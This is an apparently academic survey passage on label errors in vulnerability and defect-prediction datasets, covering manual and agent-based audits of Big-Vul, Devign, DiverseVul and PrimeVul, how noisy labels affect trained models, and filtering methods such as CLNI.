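All three teams checked only positive labels. Croft and colleagues had two raters with two to five years of security experience read the fixing commit and the vulnerability report or analyser warning, then decide whether the lines changed in the function were relevant to the reported flaw. The raters didn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.627.

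Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours checking the labels of 300 functions. Each rater had at most 15 minutes per function. Besides Big-Vul and Devign, they examined DiverseVul, a later dataset that also takes its labels from fixing commits. They accepted a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the source of the vulnerability.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, the PrimeVul paper, reports a manual check in which three people judged 50 functions per dataset and the majority verdict decided each label. One of the three, a senior security expert, led a discussion whenever a rater was unsure. The raters could also read the developers' discussions in issue trackers. The intervals below are 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

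| Dataset | Auditors | Correct positive labels | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Croft and colleagues | 38 of 70 | 54.3% | 43–65% |
| Big-Vul | Risse and colleagues | 39 of 100 | 39% | 30–49% |
| Devign | Croft and colleagues | 56 of 70 | 80% | 69–88% |
| Devign | Risse and colleagues | 47 of 100 | 47% | 38–57% |
| Devign | PrimeVul team | 12 of 50 | 24% | 14–37% |
| DiverseVul | Risse and colleagues | 65 of 100 | 65% | 55–74% |
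| D2A | Croft and colleagues | 20 of 70 | 28.6% | 19–40% |

Mined labels can be much more accurate than this. PrimeVul also audited its own two labelling rules. One labels a function vulnerable only if a security commit changed no other function, and 86% of those labels were correct. The other relies mainly on functions named in the public vulnerability record, and 92% were correct. In SVEN, a set of about 1,600 functions that experts had labelled by hand, 94% of the labels were correct.

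Croft and Risse each sorted the wrong labels by cause. Their category names differ, so the rows below match them by definition.

| Cause | Big-Vul, Croft | Big-Vul, Risse | Devign, Croft | Devign, Risse | D2A, Croft | DiverseVul, Risse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly identified fix | 46.9% | 21% | 35.7% | 54% | 100% | 3% |
| Supporting change for the fix | 28.1% | 48% | 21.4% | 38% | 0% | 66% |
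| Unrelated change | 25.0% | 31% | 42.9% | 8% | 0% | 31% |

Many repairs include supporting changes. To fix a buffer overflow, a developer may give a function a new parameter for the buffer size and then edit every caller to supply it, so the callers are labelled vulnerable too. Other changes are unrelated to the repair, such as one in FFmpeg that replaced a constant with an equivalent macro. In D2A, the analyser had placed over 97% of the warnings in its lowest reliability class.

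### Why the results for Devign differ

The three intervals for Devign do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences. The teams used different definitions of a vulnerable function. Croft and colleagues accepted a function that calls a vulnerable one, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. Risse and colleagues and the PrimeVul team both rejected such calling functions, and the PrimeVul team also required the function to be a security risk by itself.

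In one FFmpeg commit, `wma_decode_init` was labelled vulnerable. It calls the vulnerable function `init_vlc`, but the PrimeVul team classed it as benign because the developer had changed it only to match the repair. In a QEMU commit, the flaw let an attacker overload the program through repeated calls to a network function. The team also rejected the vulnerable label on one function in that commit because it only shifts some values.

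Vulnerabilities spread over several functions made up 18% of the PrimeVul team's Devign sample. Counting these as correct would raise the share of correct labels from 24% to 42%, close to the 47% that Risse and colleagues found.

The teams also disagreed about which commits fixed a vulnerability. Croft and colleagues attributed 5 of their 70 labels (7%) to a commit wrongly identified as a fix, and Risse and colleagues attributed 27 of 100. The PrimeVul team judged 58% of its sample irrelevant to security, mostly because the whole commit was irrelevant. One such commit removed code that checked for memory leaks. Raters often have only the commit message and the code change to judge by, because Devign's builders selected commits by keywords in their messages and then filtered them by hand, without using vulnerability records.

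The difference in definitions remains the better explanation for the gap. Risse and colleagues suggest another reason, that Croft's 80% also covers negative labels, but Croft's team describes examining only functions labelled vulnerable.

An error rate for Devign is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct label. Croft estimates that 80% of the labelled functions are connected to a reported flaw. The PrimeVul team estimates that 24% are vulnerable in their own right, which is closer to what a detector has to predict when it sees one function at a time.

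### Labels that depend on the calling code

Even under that stricter definition, it may be impossible to tell from a single function whether it is vulnerable. `ResizeOutputTensors`, a function in TensorFlow Lite, divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the callers, because the division is safe if all of them check the value first.

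Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable and judged that a reader could not detect any of the flaws from the function alone. The two raters agreed on 98% of these judgements (κ = 0.96). Most of the missing information was in other functions that the code calls or in the values of its arguments.

They also took 90 functions labelled secure and, for each one, tried to invent a program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. Those 82 may still be safe in their real programs, but their code alone doesn't show that.

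*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, less extreme estimate. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 138 vulnerable functions, and the model classed 99 of them (71.7%) as needing evidence from outside the function. Each function came with a summary of the confirmed defect, which indicated what to look for, so the model probably classed more functions as decidable on their own than a reader without the summary would.

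Even when a dataset favours simpler fixes, a function's label can still depend on code outside it. PrimeVul's builders tried to avoid commits that changed several functions, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a PrimeVul function whose label depends on how other code calls it and on the global state of an optimiser.

Auditors therefore need the whole program, at the version the label refers to. Raters who see only the function may agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can make the same false assumption about its callers. In *LLMVul* (2026), two raters judged 100 functions from only the function body and a suspected flaw type, and reached a kappa of 0.79. That is higher than in either Croft's or Risse's audit, where the raters also had the commit.

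### Language models as raters

Expert time limits the size of manual audits, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of the rating. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) gave ten rating tasks to six models and compared the models' answers with existing human ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also handles more than two raters and missing answers. The values below are averages for the three best models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

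| Task | Between people | Person and model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a code summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Did a code change resolve an analyser's warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The models did worst on the last task, which is the closest to auditing mined labels. People agreed strongly about the warnings, but the models didn't agree with them or with each other. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using agreement between models as a first test, since it needs no human ratings. Across the ten tasks, it correlated with agreement between models and people (0.65). If agreement between models exceeds 0.5, they recommend letting a model replace one human rating per example. Replacing more would inflate the measured agreement, because models tend to agree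 with each other more than people do.

High agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are correct, although low agreement is a useful warning. The models agreed closely with each other on the conciseness of summaries, but barely with people. Models from one family may share the same errors.

These models are more than two years old, and newer ones do better on at least some tasks. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a model sorted software engineering papers into 22 problem types. Its kappa with two human raters was between 0.64 and 0.80, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.62. Sorting papers requires much less knowledge of a program than judging a vulnerability does, so this result is weak evidence about how well newer models label vulnerabilities.

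A team that wants to use a model still has to test it on its own task. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a formal test of whether a model may replace human raters, which requires at least three people to label the same examples. Human labels can also be wrong. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026) cites an analysis of technical debt in which 90% of a tool's apparent false positives were labelling errors.

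### Attacking the labelled function

Running the code gives stronger evidence than reading it. Nong and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder" for vulnerability data, from bare labels to patches to working exploits. An exploit that runs shows that the faulty behaviour can be reached in the tested environment. Few such exploits are available, however. They cite a finding that 78.9% of publicly recorded vulnerabilities have none, and a benchmark that began with 448 vulnerabilities and ended with 23 working examples.

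Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to build the missing tests. Their VulValidate audit applies the procedure from the zstd example to all 35,849 positive labels in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. If the labelled function never runs during an attack, the agent changes the input or the entry point. If the function runs but the disputed line does not, the agent changes the triggering condition. The agent also saves everything needed to replay the test.

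When the agent cannot build or attack the whole program, it extracts the real function and runs it with a small test driver. This test gives weaker evidence about real attacks, because the driver might pass values that the program never would. Zhang and Chen therefore require the driver to preserve the function's relevant checks and calling conditions.

A label counts as confirmed if the test exposes a real defect and traces it to the labelled function. The requirements for rejecting a label are stricter. The attack must fail to expose a defect in the function, and the record must pass seven checks:

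1. A replay script, exit codes and complete logs document the test.
2. A trace or coverage record shows that the labelled function ran.
3. The agent saved an input or condition aimed at the suspected flaw.
4. The detection tool was able to observe that kind of flaw.
5. The record states what the agent tried, for how long, and why it stopped.
6. The tested code matches the complete function in the original project.
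7. Hit counts or similar evidence show that the disputed line or branch ran.

The agent must also use the source code to explain why the original label is wrong, for example because an existing check already handles the attack. Without this explanation, the label stays undecided.

| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerable | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
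| Corrected to non-vulnerable | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |

The last two rows leave a range for the true share of correct labels. If the agent's decisions are right, between 40.5% and 56.6% of Big-Vul's positive labels are correct, depending on how many of the unresolved labels are correct. The range for DiverseVul is about twice as wide, from 55.7% to 89.4%. PrimeVul's range is 92.2% to 98.6%, which supports its builders' favourable audit.

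Zhang and Chen then reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions themselves without seeing what the agent had decided. They supported 90 to 92% of the agent's confirmations and 93 to 99% of its corrections, depending on the dataset. They contradicted 12 decisions and found too little evidence for another 24. In one rejected confirmation, the program had crashed in the caller before the labelled function received the disputed input. Both reviewers had helped to write the criteria, so their check was not fully independent.

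The agent's labels can be compared with earlier human labels. On 92 Big-Vul functions, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues in 77.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Risse's and Croft's teams had the same kappa with each other on the 70 functions both had examined. The agent's kappa with Croft's team was lower, at 0.36 on 63 functions. On 87 DiverseVul functions, the agent's kappa with Risse's team was 0.50.

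Much of this disagreement also comes from different definitions. The agent and Risse's team disagreed on 21 Big-Vul functions. The agent had confirmed 17 of them as vulnerable, but the team considered those 17 secure because either the reported flaw was in another function or the commit was not a security fix. VulValidate confirms a function if the test finds any real defect in it, even one unrelated to the reported vulnerability.

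The audit cost about 60,000 US dollars, or 1.67 dollars per label, and each label took around 20 minutes of agent time. Risse and colleagues needed about half an hour of expert time per function. At this price, auditing every positive label in a dataset is affordable, while the manual audits had to rely on samples. However, the agent made each decision only once, so nobody knows how often a second run would reach a different result.

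### When no attack succeeds

A successful attack proves that a defect exists, but an attack may fail only because the agent tried the wrong input. Triggering the zstd overflow required filling a buffer exactly, and the program would have shown no error without a memory checker. Most of VulValidate's seven checks are there to rule out such failures.

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. One Big-Vul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The extract compiles and runs without trouble because the invalid memory access is in the missing part. For two other entries, the agent reached the labelled function but never ran the branches that the fix changed.

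Comparing the old and fixed versions of a function can also mislead. The agent first marked one DiverseVul function as non-vulnerable, but the reviewers found an overflow that the fix had not removed. The lack of a difference between the two versions therefore didn't show whether the original was safe.

A corrected label therefore means that the suspected flaw did not appear under the tested conditions and that the reason is visible in the source code. The function may still contain a different flaw. Zhang and Chen exclude the 8,520 unresolved labels from their corrected datasets instead of counting them as safe. This avoids many wrong negative labels, but it may remove vulnerabilities that are unusually hard to trigger, which would make the remaining ones unrepresentative.

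Most of the original non-vulnerable labels have not been checked. Zhang and Chen attacked only functions labelled vulnerable, yet their corrected release contains 521,701 functions labelled non-vulnerable, nearly all of which kept their original label. Comparing copies of the same function exposes some errors. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets, 2,707 (10.5%) were also labelled non-vulnerable, usually in a different dataset. This method cannot find a vulnerable function whose copies are all labelled non-vulnerable.

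## What wrong training labels do to a model

A model learns to predict the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. When most of the errors are defective or vulnerable examples labeled negative, the model usually finds fewer such examples. The drop can be negligible or severe, depending mainly on how many of these examples are mislabeled and whether the errors follow a pattern. Most of the experiments below tested models on cleaner labels than those in the training data, so a lower score reflects a worse model.

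### What an ideal model learns

Class-dependent noise is the easiest case to calculate. Let p be the true probability that a function is vulnerable, given what the model can see of it. Write a for η₊, the share of vulnerable functions labelled "non-vulnerable", and b for η₋, the share of sound ones labelled "vulnerable". A function can then have the label "vulnerable" for two reasons. Either it is vulnerable and kept the right label, with probability (1 − a)p, or it is sound and received a wrong one, with probability b(1 − p). The probability of a positive label is the sum of the two:

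q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b.

With unlimited training data, an ideal model learns q instead of p. If it flags every function with a score above 0.5, it flags those whose true probability exceeds

(0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b).

If a = 0.4 and b = 0, 40% of the vulnerable functions lack their label and all positive labels are correct. The model then learns q = 0.6p and flags a function only if its true probability of being vulnerable exceeds 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The table shows the effect on 1,000 invented functions in four groups.

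| Functions | Truly vulnerable | True probability | Learned score | Flagged after clean training | Flagged after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | yes | no |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | no | no |
| 700 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.03 | no | no |

The model finds 160 of the 225 vulnerable functions (71% recall) when trained on clean labels, but 90 (40% recall) when trained on noisy labels. Precision rises from 80% to 90% because the model trained on noisy labels flags only the clearest cases.

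In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 restores the original decisions. Whenever a + b is below 1, a function with a higher p also has a higher q, so the noise changes the scores but not their order. AUROC and PR-AUC, measured against the correct labels, therefore stay the same. If they fall in an experiment, something other than a shifted threshold has damaged the model.

Wrong positive labels alone make the model flag more functions. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, it flags every function with a true probability above 0.375. If a and b are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5. If more than half of the positives lack their label and b is 0, no score can reach 0.5 and the model flags nothing.

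### Where the derivation fails

Real training sets are limited in size, and noise makes the difference between the classes harder to detect. With a = b = 0.3, a function that is certainly vulnerable is labeled positive 70% of the time, and one that is certainly sound is labeled positive 30% of the time. The gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to 40, which is the factor 1 − a − b in the formula. The model can still learn the correct order of the functions from the data, but it needs more examples to do so.

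The derivation also assumes that a and b are the same for every example. Suppose one function has a true probability of 0.8 of being vulnerable, but its project leaves 60% of vulnerabilities unlabelled. Another has a true probability of 0.5, and its project leaves 10% unlabelled. Their learned scores are 0.32 and 0.45, so the safer function ranks higher, and no single threshold can flag the riskier one without also flagging the safer one.

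A neural network may also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning how often they occur. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) randomly changed half of the training labels, then trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads code as a sequence. Its accuracy on clean validation data peaked after about 15 passes through the training data. After that, the network was fitting the wrong labels, so its validation accuracy declined while its error on the noisy training data kept falling.

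The threshold calculation applies only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the original class ratio. This condition often fails because many classifiers output scores that are too extreme, and many researchers rebalance the classes before training.

### Random errors added to defect data

Researchers can measure the effect of noise by adding errors to data they trust. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dealing with Noise in Defect Prediction*, did this for models that predict defective commits in three projects and defective files in two Eclipse components, SWT and Debug. They chose projects whose developers kept good records. In SWT, 92% of the reported bugs had a link to a code change, and in Debug, 96% did. They divided each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and changed labels only in the training data.

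When a dataset had many defective examples, mislabeling only the defective files or only the clean ones did little damage. On SWT, a Bayes Net, a classifier that combines the probabilities of many features, started with an F1 of 0.79. Its F1 was still about 0.78 when either 60% of the defective files were labeled clean or 60% of the clean files were labeled defective. Kim and colleagues suggest that defective examples have features in common, so the ones still labeled correctly are enough to learn from.

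An ideal model with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged nothing once 60% of the positive labels were missing. The Bayes Net probably avoided this because such classifiers often give scores close to 0 or 1, so a moderate shift does not move them across the threshold. The F1 of a support vector machine (SVM) fell quickly as more defective files lost their labels.

Labeling errors in both directions were more harmful than errors in only one. The table shows F1 on SWT after Kim and colleagues flipped a random share of all training labels. Bagging combines the votes of several models, here small neural networks.

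| Classifier | 15% flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.350 |
| Bayes Net | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.249 |
| SVM | 0.594 | 0.339 | 0.353 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.374 |

At 45%, all four classifiers did worse than flagging half the files at random, which would give an F1 of about 0.47. The formula helps explain why two-sided noise is worse. Removing 40% of the positive labels shrinks the gap between the classes to 60% of its original size, while flipping 40% of all labels shrinks it to 20%.

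Kim and colleagues concluded that performance falls significantly once 20 to 35% of the labels are wrong in both directions. This range is a poor guide for small datasets. One of their commit datasets, also from Eclipse, had only 67 defective commits and 592 clean ones. Labelling 20% of the clean commits as defective mislabelled about 118 commits, almost twice the number of truly defective ones, and F1 fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

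A small drop in F1 can also mean that a model has lost most of its advantage over random guessing. For the email client Columba, F1 fell by only 0.1 to 0.15 when 60% of all labels were flipped, but it had started at just over 0.5, and random guessing would have scored 0.37.

### Errors from real projects

Kim and colleagues warned that real errors might follow patterns that random flips do not reproduce. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction*, tested this with 3,931 issue reports that Herzig and colleagues had reclassified by hand. The reports covered 22 releases of two Java projects, Jackrabbit and Lucene. Of the reports filed as defects, 24% in Jackrabbit and 29% in Lucene described something else. Only 1 to 2% of the other reports were really defects.

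For each release, they built three versions of the training data. One used the corrected report types, one used the original types, and one had the same number of errors placed at random. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict which files were defective from ten measurements, such as the number of commits and the experience of a file's developers. They repeated this 1,000 times with resampled training data and tested every model on clean labels.

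Training on the original types instead of the corrected ones hardly changed precision. The median ratio between the two models' precision was 1 in both projects, and 95% of the ratios lay between about 0.9 and 1.2. Recall fell considerably. Models trained on the original types reached 68% of the recall of models trained on the corrected types in Jackrabbit, and 56% in Lucene.

The drop in recall is surprising because nearly all the errors were clean files labelled defective. According to the formula, such errors should make a model flag more files and raise its recall. One possible reason for the drop is that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues rebalanced the training data by repeating defective files and dropping clean ones. Each mislabelled file then takes a place among the positives, so the model sees fewer copies of the truly defective files. They did not test this explanation.

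The errors also changed which measurements appeared to matter. When models were trained on the original types, 80 to 85% of the measurements in the most influential group stayed there, but as few as 18% of those in the second and third groups kept their rank. A team that uses a defect model to decide what to improve in its development process should therefore rely only on the strongest predictors.

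Missed positives can be much more common than in these two projects. *Impact of Label Noise and Efficacy of Noise Filters* (Khan, Niloy and colleagues, 2020) compares two sets of labels for each of 32 datasets from nine open-source systems. One set came from the usual rules, such as the six-month window after a release, and the other from the releases that developers named as affected in the issue tracker. If the second set is correct, the rules missed 63% of the defective files in the median dataset and wrongly labelled 4% of the clean ones as defective.

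Khan and colleagues found large drops in performance for most classifiers, although the datasets' builders had called the effect on models modest. The table shows the average difference in performance between models trained on the two sets of labels, when tested against the developers' labels.

| Classifier | Loss in MCC | Loss in PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Decision tree | 0.116 | 0.082 |
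| Logistic regression | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| SVM | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The losses in PR-AUC show that the noise made the models worse at ranking files and didn't only shift the threshold. Either the remaining data was too weak or the errors depended on the files themselves. Random forests lost the most, despite their reputation for resisting noise. Naive Bayes lost little, as did the Bayes Net in Kim's experiments. Khan and colleagues suggest that this tolerance may partly explain the good results of naive Bayes in older defect studies, which also used noisy data.

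They also introduced the two kinds of error separately, changing only labels that the rules had got wrong. Missed positives reduced performance much faster than wrong positives did. The developers' lists of affected releases are often incomplete, so the true share of missed defects may be even higher.

Tracing errors similarly affect the interpretation of models that predict risky commits. In *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained models on labels from four SZZ variants and tested them all on labels from RA-SZZ, which they chose as the least likely to mislabel commits. They found that mislabelling was more likely to affect the second and third most important measurements, except in random forests.

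Later evidence weakens the case for using RA-SZZ labels as the test labels, as Fan's experiment did, because RA-SZZ did worse than basic SZZ in the comparison by Kondo and colleagues. If the test labels contained many errors, they favoured the model trained on RA-SZZ labels, because it had learned from the same kind of mistake.

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that label errors lowered the F1 of mainstream detectors by 20.7% on average in the worst case. The damage can be greater on individual datasets. Croft's team found that LineVul learned nothing from D2A until they removed the copies with contradictory labels from its training data.

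### Why random and real errors lead to different conclusions

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that random errors were more harmful than real ones at the same error rate. Models trained on randomly misfiled reports had only 84 to 90% of the recall of those trained on the real mistakes. Khan and colleagues concluded instead that real noise is much harder to handle than random noise, but they did not hold the number of errors constant, so the two results are compatible.

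The overall error rate is a poor guide to how many positives are missing. In Khan's median dataset, 13% of all labels were wrong, well below the range in which Kim and colleagues saw serious damage. In a project with 200 defective files and 1,500 clean ones, flipping 13% of the labels at random would mislabel 26 defective files as clean. At Khan's median rates for each class, the rules would mislabel about 126 defective files as clean, although only 11% of all labels would be wrong.

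The pattern of the errors also matters. In Jackrabbit and Lucene, the best predictor of a misfiled report was how often the person who filed it had misfiled reports before. A model using this and eight other measurements identified misfiled defect reports with an average F1 of 0.70 in Jackrabbit and 0.73 in Lucene, compared with 0.19 for random guessing.

Wrong labels may do less harm when they affect files that already resemble defective ones. For example, an improvement request misfiled as a bug often leads to edits in a file that developers change frequently, and frequent change is also a sign of defects. A random error is more likely to affect a file that looks clean, where it contradicts what the model has learned from other examples. This would explain the result for misfiled reports, although nobody has tested it directly.

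Missed positives can do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. With random errors, some examples of every kind of defect keep their label, so the model can still learn from them. If developers consistently leave one kind of bug unlinked, or analysts rarely report one kind of vulnerability, the model may see almost no labelled examples of it. Experiments that inject random errors therefore measure how well a model tolerates careless mistakes, but their results do not carry over to mined labels with the same error rate.

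### Labels that arrive late

Many missed positives are vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. A development team has to train on them as negatives, but a researcher who labels the same releases years later knows about many of them.

Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues measured how models are affected when their training labels miss vulnerabilities discovered later, using the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark, in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (2019). They trained random forests on earlier releases and tested them on the next one. They compared training labels that included all later discoveries, which they call the perfect labelling assumption, with labels that included only the vulnerabilities known at the time of training. The test labels were complete in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training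 labels on the model.

With the labels known at the time, the average MCC was 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark, which is close to no association for Linux and Wireshark. The drop is so large because vulnerabilities usually become public only after the release that contains them, so a training set labelled at release time has very few positives. The share a in the formula approaches 1 for the newest code.

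Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, repeated the test on two PHP applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle, with 126 vulnerabilities between them. They first mixed past and future data, then trained only on past releases with complete labels, and finally used only the labels known at the time. Models performed considerably worse in the second and third settings than in the first. The third setting also restricted the test labels, so a model that correctly flagged a vulnerability not yet discovered was scored as raising a false alarm. Part of any drop in performance in that setting may therefore come from the scoring.

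In *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) asked whether detectors improve from year to year as more vulnerabilities become known. They used data from Linux, OpenSSL and the PDF library Poppler, plus a mixed collection from the US National Vulnerability Database. For each year, they trained five models on the functions whose vulnerability records had appeared by then. They tested each model on held-out functions from the same period and on functions whose records appeared the following year.

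Three of the five models, including CodeBERT and LineVul, had significantly lower recall on the following year's functions. The differences in precision were not significant. The models showed little sign of improving over time, although the Linux training set grew from 7,668 functions in 2012 to 38,014 in 2019. Only one of 40 tests for a trend in precision or recall showed a significant increase.

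This is weaker evidence about label noise than the experiment by Jimenez and colleagues. Paramitha and colleagues left a function out of the training data until its record appeared, rather than labeling it negative, so their training sets contained no late labels of this kind. The results mainly show how well a detector handles the following year's vulnerabilities. The trend tests also covered at most nine yearly results per dataset, too few to rule out gradual improvement.

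In an additional experiment, Paramitha and colleagues added functions that were considered safe at the time but later turned out to be vulnerable. They added them only to the test data and labelled them as negative. Recall stayed the same for most models, while precision dropped. The models had correctly flagged most of these functions as vulnerable, but under the labels of the time, these flags counted as false alarms.

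They excluded large language models because these models' training data already contains past vulnerabilities and their fixes. A fair test would need a separate model for each year, trained only on text from before that year.

### Whether large pretrained models suffer less

Most current code models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled code and text, then from a smaller labelled dataset in a step called fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step protects a model against wrong labels in the second. They used Java250, a dataset of 75,000 Java programs, where the model has to recognise which of 250 programming problems each program solves. The dataset's creators had checked the labels, so Wang and colleagues could treat them as correct and add errors to the 45,000 training examples.

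They added two kinds of label error. Random errors changed a program's label to any of the other 249 classes. Flip errors always changed a given class to the same neighbouring class, as might happen if people regularly confused two categories. The table gives accuracy on clean test data. GIN is a network that reads a program as a graph, and UniXcoder is a pretrained model similar to CodeBERT.

| Training labels | LSTM | GIN | CodeBERT | UniXcoder |
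|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.0% | 93.2% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| 50% random errors | 56.6% | 78.7% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| 20% flip errors | 77.6% | 81.5% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| 40% flip errors | 56.3% | 61.4% | 85.6% | 90.2% |

Even with random errors in half of the labels, the pretrained models lost only about 2 percentage points, while the LSTM lost 36. CodeBERT reached its best validation accuracy within a few passes through the data and stayed near it for many more, whereas the LSTM's accuracy declined because of memorisation. Wang and colleagues attribute the pretrained models' robustness to what they had learned before fine-tuning.

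Models tolerate random label errors unusually well when there are 250 classes, because the errors are spread across many wrong classes. If half of a class's labels are wrong, each wrong class receives only about 0.2% of the labels. Flip errors all go to a single wrong class, so at a 40% error rate that class receives 40% of the labels and the correct class keeps 60%. The pretrained models lost between 8 and 12 points at that rate. Vulnerability detection normally has only two classes, so every error replaces the correct class with the same wrong one. The flip results are therefore the better guide to vulnerability detection, although recognising Java250 programs is a much easier task than finding vulnerabilities.

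The pretrained models in this experiment had about 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, on language tasks instead of code. The table shows how accurately these models classified reviews as positive or negative after fine-tuning with flipped labels.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
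|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models tolerated 20% wrong labels fairly well but lost much more performance at 40%. The largest model was the most robust at 40%, but Qwen2 did far worse than the smaller GPT-2, so size alone does not explain the differences. Some results are erratic. In a question-answering task, Llama-2's F1 fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers in the training data, but only to 73.9 with 40%. Differences between individual results may therefore reflect chance variation between training runs.

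The fine-tuning method may matter too. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only a small set of added parameters for the other two models. They cite earlier work in which training only added parameters generally resisted label noise better, probably because a small set of parameters can memorise fewer individual errors. Typing and grammar mistakes in the input text usually did little harm, so the models were sensitive specifically to wrong answers.

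These experiments used artificial errors, and models may not tolerate real ones as well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study of BERT, whose design CodeBERT largely follows. BERT tolerated artificial label noise, but its performance dropped substantially when the errors were realistic and depended on the example, as they do in mined code labels.

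## Removing wrong labels and training despite them

A team with noisy training data can look for wrong labels and remove or correct them before training (denoising), or keep them and use a training method that limits their influence. Denoising with simple rules takes almost no resources, statistical filters need a few extra training runs, and language models and human experts add a cost for every example.

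Most of these methods work well against random errors that researchers add to clean data. On mined labels, the gains are smaller and harder to measure, because the test labels often contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. In an experiment on the Firefox browser, adding vulnerabilities that became known later helped far more than any algorithm.

### Stricter labelling rules

The cheapest approach is to keep only those labels that a simple rule makes plausible. PrimeVul's builders merged the security commits from Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, but left out Devign because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. As *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* explains, they then labelled a function vulnerable if it met at least one of three conditions:

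1. The security commit changed no other function.
2. The vulnerability's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function.
3. The description names the function's file, and the commit changed no other function in that file.

The repaired versions and the unchanged functions from the same commits became the negative examples. If no function in a commit met a condition, the builders dropped the whole commit.

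These rules produce accurate labels (86 to 92% correct in the builders' own audit) but a smaller dataset. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, while DiverseVul, one of its four sources, has 18,945. A repair that changes several functions rarely satisfies the rules, so flaws that involve more than one function are probably underrepresented.

Five code models reached an F1 of 18 to 21% on PrimeVul's test set when trained on PrimeVul, compared with 2 to 6% when trained on Big-Vul. The test labels were mined but mostly correct. The difference may come from PrimeVul's cleaner training labels, its wider coverage (755 projects to Big-Vul's 348), or its use of the same labeling rules for training and test data.

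### Comparing each label with its neighbours

If a file has the label "clean" but the files most similar to it are all defective, its label may be wrong. Kim and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called CLNI (Closest List Noise Identification), which works as follows:

1. For each file, find the five files with the most similar measurements, ignoring any that are already under suspicion.
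2. Mark the file as suspicious if at least three of the five have the other label.
3. Repeat until two successive lists of suspicious files are at least 99% the same.
4. Flip the labels of the files on the final list.

They tested CLNI on their SWT data, with randomly flipped training labels and unaltered test labels. The table shows F1 before and after cleaning.

| Classifier | 15% flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
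|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.781 → 0.803 | 0.350 → 0.505 |
| Bayes Net | 0.781 → 0.793 | 0.777 → 0.802 | 0.249 → 0.762 |
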